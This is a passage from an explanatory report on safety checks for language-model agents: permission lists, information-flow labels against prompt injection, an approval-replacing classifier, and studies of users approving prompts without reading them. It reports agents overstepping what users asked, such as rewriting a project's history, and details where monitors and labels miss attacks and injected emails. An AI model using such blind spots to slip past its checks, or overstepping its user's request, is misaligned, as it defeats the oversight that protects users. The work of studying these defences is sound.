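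Counting interventions is therefore a poor way to measure false alarms if the agent was trained under the shield being tested. Hobbs and colleagues suggest using such counts to compare different monitors on the same controller. They also list as measures the size and timing of each intervention and how much freedom the monitor leaves the controller.

People can come to rely on a safety system too. A test pilot quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory warned that "the pilot cannot use Auto GCAS as a crutch" and should fly as if it weren't there. A learned agent would also need to act as if its shield weren't there, even if no one ever deliberately removed it, because a system like Auto GCAS doesn't intervene when one of its components fails.

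## Language-model agents: permission prompts and data-flow rules

A shield for a learned pilot can use equations of motion to predict whether an action is dangerous, but there are no such equations for an agent built on a language model. The user makes a request in ordinary language, and the model picks an action, such as running a command, reading a file or sending a message. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model picks the next action. Whether deleting a file is harmful depends on what the file contains and what the user wanted.

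Developers therefore use cruder checks. One requires a person's approval for any action not on an approved list. Another labels data by where it came from and blocks actions that could let an outsider's text steer the agent or leak private data. Both restrict whole classes of actions because some might be dangerous, so they also stop many harmless ones.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a system for scientific computing, gives a typical approved list. By default, its coding agents may read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. They must ask before submitting any workflow or writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a write could change the agent's own permission settings. The list groups actions by type and place, so correcting a typo outside the project triggers the same permission prompt as rewriting those settings.

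A program can also draw up a separate list of permissions for each task, but it may leave out something the agent needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared two models that predict which permissions a task requires. The stricter one, RoBERTa-large, withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku did so in 11% but left more risk from unneeded permissions.

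### An outside email and a message to a colleague

The data-flow check is mainly a defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a text it will read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and uses a second label to record who may read it. Whatever the model writes counts as untrusted if the model has read anything untrusted. The agent may take a consequential action, such as sending a message, only if the decision is based entirely on trusted data.

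Suppose a user writes, "If the supplier has confirmed Friday's delivery, ask Maria to clear the loading bay." The agent opens the supplier's email, which confirms the delivery. The email comes from outside the company, so it is untrusted, and so is everything the model writes after reading it. The check therefore blocks the message to Maria.

The message is harmless, but the check treats this email like every other outside email, including one with a hidden instruction to send Maria's salary to a stranger. This is the existential abstraction from the first section, with all outside emails in one group. The label also persists, which security researchers call label creep. If the user next asks for a meeting room, the check blocks the booking too, although it has nothing to do with the supplier.

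Finer labels remove some of these false alarms. FIDES can label the parts of an email separately, for example marking the sender's address as trusted if the mail server has authenticated it, but the body as untrusted. It stores the body under a name such as EMAIL_1 and shows the model only the name. This would prevent the false alarm if the user had asked the agent to forward the email to Maria. The model can tell the program to send EMAIL_1 without reading it, so nothing in it affects whether it is sent or to whom.

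The loading-bay request needs another refinement, because the agent's next step depends on whether the supplier confirmed. FIDES can pass EMAIL_1 to a second model that has no tools, and restrict its output to yes or no on whether the supplier has confirmed Friday. The main model receives only the "yes" and writes to Maria. A malicious email could still cause a wrong "yes", and Maria would clear the bay unnecessarily, but it could not change the recipient or attach a file.

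This second step also relaxes the rule. The "yes" comes from an untrusted email, so the original rule would still block the message. Someone has to decide that an untrusted yes-or-no answer is acceptable because it is too short to carry an instruction.

### Tasks completed with and without the checks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in four simulated settings. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when nobody was attacking them. The basic agent reads everything directly, while FIDES hides untrusted data as described above, but in this version without forced yes-or-no answers.

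| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, checks off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, checks on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, checks off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, checks on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the checks cut the basic agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%. FIDES completed 50% with the checks on. Travel is an exception to these losses because many of its tools are allowed to run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no private data leaks. The checks stopped every attack in the benchmark that broke the rules, while 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent without them.

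False alarms explain less than a third of the gap between FIDES and the unprotected agent. Even with its checks off, FIDES completed only 61% of tasks, so about 24 of the 34 lost percentage points came from the extra work of handling hidden data. For instance, GPT-4o sometimes confused the names of stored items. A stronger model, o1, raised the completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68% with the checks on.

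Refining the analysis cannot remove some of the remaining alarms. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. The user wants untrusted text to influence a payment, which the rule forbids. The false alarm occurs even though the labels are correct, because the rule is stricter than the user's wishes.

CaMeL, another design from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. Its planning model never sees untrusted data, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains. That model writes the whole plan as a short program based on the user's request, and a second model without tools reads the emails and files. In the loading bay example, the program would already contain the line "if confirmed, message Maria" before the second model read the email. The email could determine whether that line runs,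 but it could not add a new one.

Estimates of how much this reduces task completion differ. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss from systems such as CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30% of completed tasks. The loss also depends on the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL to teams of agents and tested it with five models, and the strongest models lost only a modest share of tasks.

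### How often the user has to answer

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to the data-flow rules, because the protected agent has to finish without help while the unprotected one may take any action. Real products rarely give an agent that much freedom. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, reads freely but asks the user before other actions. A fairer test lets every agent ask for permission and counts how often it asks.

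The researchers who ran this test, on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, also developed Prudentia, which extends FIDES. Prudentia's number of approvals is calculated from their statement that it needed 2.9 times fewer than the agent without labels.

| Agent | Approvals over the whole benchmark | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
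| Basic labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

These runs contained no attacks, and the count covers only tasks the agent completed, so every approval request in the table is a false alarm. Data-flow rules reduce these false alarms because the labels identify many actions that don't need approval. Real users would probably face more requests than the table shows, because the count leaves out failed runs, and in most of those the agent kept trying actions that the check had blocked.

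Prudentia gives the model the rules and identifies untrusted data so that the model can plan around them. This is a little like retraining a controller until it passes its check, but Prudentia changes only the model's instructions. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 75.7% for FIDES.

Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a text instead of the actions that follow from it. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items. If the user confirms that the email is trustworthy, the agent can carry out all ten without asking again. That saves nine questions, but a user who overlooks one bad item approves it along with the rest.

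### Removing labels, and the flows that slip through

Some of the spreading is unnecessary. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, studied how open-source programs call language models and found that 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. Giving the output every input's label is therefore right for about seven inputs in eight in a single call. The errors accumulate when an agent makes many calls and never drops a label.

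Dividing the work among several agents helps a little, since each one reads less. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated such teams without a language model. Sensitive labels spread least when agents could pass results directly to each other. In a team of five, routing everything through a central agent added about five percentage points to the share of actions under a sensitive label. Labels spread less in larger teams, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the team's size. No arrangement reliably prevented label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a controlled way to remove labels.

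Sightline does this by measuring attention, the weight a model gives each earlier piece of text when it writes the next one. It learns from labelled examples what attention to an unused input looks like, and removes the labels of inputs that fit the pattern. On 120 recorded steps of an AgentDojo agent, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the real flows. A rule that used the remaining labels caught all 34 actions that carried out an attack.

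Xu and colleagues also proved that a model can assign very little attention to an input that still determines its output. Any method that removes labels because attention is low may therefore miss a real flow. Sightline can keep the average miss rate below a chosen limit, but only if new calls resemble the ones used to set its threshold. This assumption is doubtful if an attacker writes the email.

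A rule that never drops a label catches every violation it covers, but some harms fall outside it. Costa and colleagues prove their guarantee only for data that flows directly into an action, so an observer may still learn something from which actions the agent takes. The rule also doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, such as misunderstanding a trusted request and deleting the wrong folder, because the labels are all correct in that case.

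*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on 400 scenarios that include such indirect influence, and counted 106 false alarms and 92 missed flows. Many of the misses involved text the agent had reworded, or saved and used in a later session. NeuroTaint, the tool the paper introduces, had 16 false alarms and 13 misses. It looks for similar meaning as well as direct connections, so it can also miss a flow when the wording leaves little trace.

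### A classifier in place of the prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts. The company introduced auto mode as an alternative, in which a language-model classifier decides in the user's place.

Actions that only read, and edits inside the project, run without going through the classifier. For most other actions, a first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block if uncertain. A second stage reasons about any action the first flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved.

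Anthropic measured false alarms on real actions by its staff's agents. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overstepping missed (52 real cases) | Leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

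The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms and lets through roughly two and a half times as many oversteps. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

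The basic data-flow rule blocks the message to Maria every time, along with every other consequential action that follows untrusted text. A classifier would probably let the message through, but it would also let through some harmful actions, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Even the first stage, which is supposed to err on the side of blocking, misses some harmful actions.

In the earlier example of 10,000 actions with ten unsafe ones, the full classifier would raise about 40 false alarms and eight true ones. Google's programmers would not tolerate such a high share of false alarms, but here the agent handles the alarms. It receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry. The system asks a person to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

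In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans. Later versions start in it on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that changes to the classifier cut its misses on a set of staged attacks from 12% to 7%. The company credits better information, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic gives no new false-alarm rate, so the classifier may be blocking more harmless actions than before.

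### What a high approval rate can mean

By August, Claude Code users' approval rate for permission prompts had reached 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but careful users could produce the same rate. Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. A user who refuses those ten and 20 harmless ones approves 97%, as does a user who refuses 30 at random and probably catches none of the dangerous ones.

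Telling these users apart requires knowing which actions were dangerous. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one of each tester's prompts with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is strong evidence of inattention, and the decline suggests that the prompts themselves help cause it. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also found that serious unintended harm was more common in manually approved sessions (6.3%) than in auto-mode sessions (2.4%). This comparison is weaker evidence because it covers only sessions that a safety system had already flagged, and people may choose different modes for different kinds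 of work.

The same figures suggest that most prompts are also false alarms. Users refuse 3% of prompts. If they catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, then at most 22% of prompts (3/13.6) can be about dangerous commands, and at least 78% are false alarms. With the 5% catch rate from long sessions, the minimum drops to 40%. Independent reviewers could measure the share directly by judging a random sample of approved prompts.

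People do better under other conditions. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones and blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. They saw only 18 prompts, in plain language, and unwanted actions were common, so staying alert was easier than in a long coding session.

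Users who approve an action outside the task are not always being inattentive, either. Of the participants who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of those who allowed the call probably liked the idea.

Yan also tried to reduce the number of prompts by letting another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The average number of prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of unwanted actions that this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Assignment was not fully random, because Yan recruited extra people for this group.

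Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission prompts in *Let the Agent Do It?*. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read the prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

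According to Anthropic, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Approval rates don't count actions that never led to a prompt.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists evidence that could show whether approval is a real safeguard, including how long people take to answer, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice harmless but wrong proposals planted as a test. Edits are useful evidence because they are hard to make without reading the proposal. Some tools already let users change an action before approving it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

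Even an attentive user may not have enough information to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie outside the action. A prompt that shows only the message to Maria doesn't reveal whether the request came from the user or from a stranger's email. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the data's origin and labels in the prompt, but they leave designing and testing such prompts to future work.
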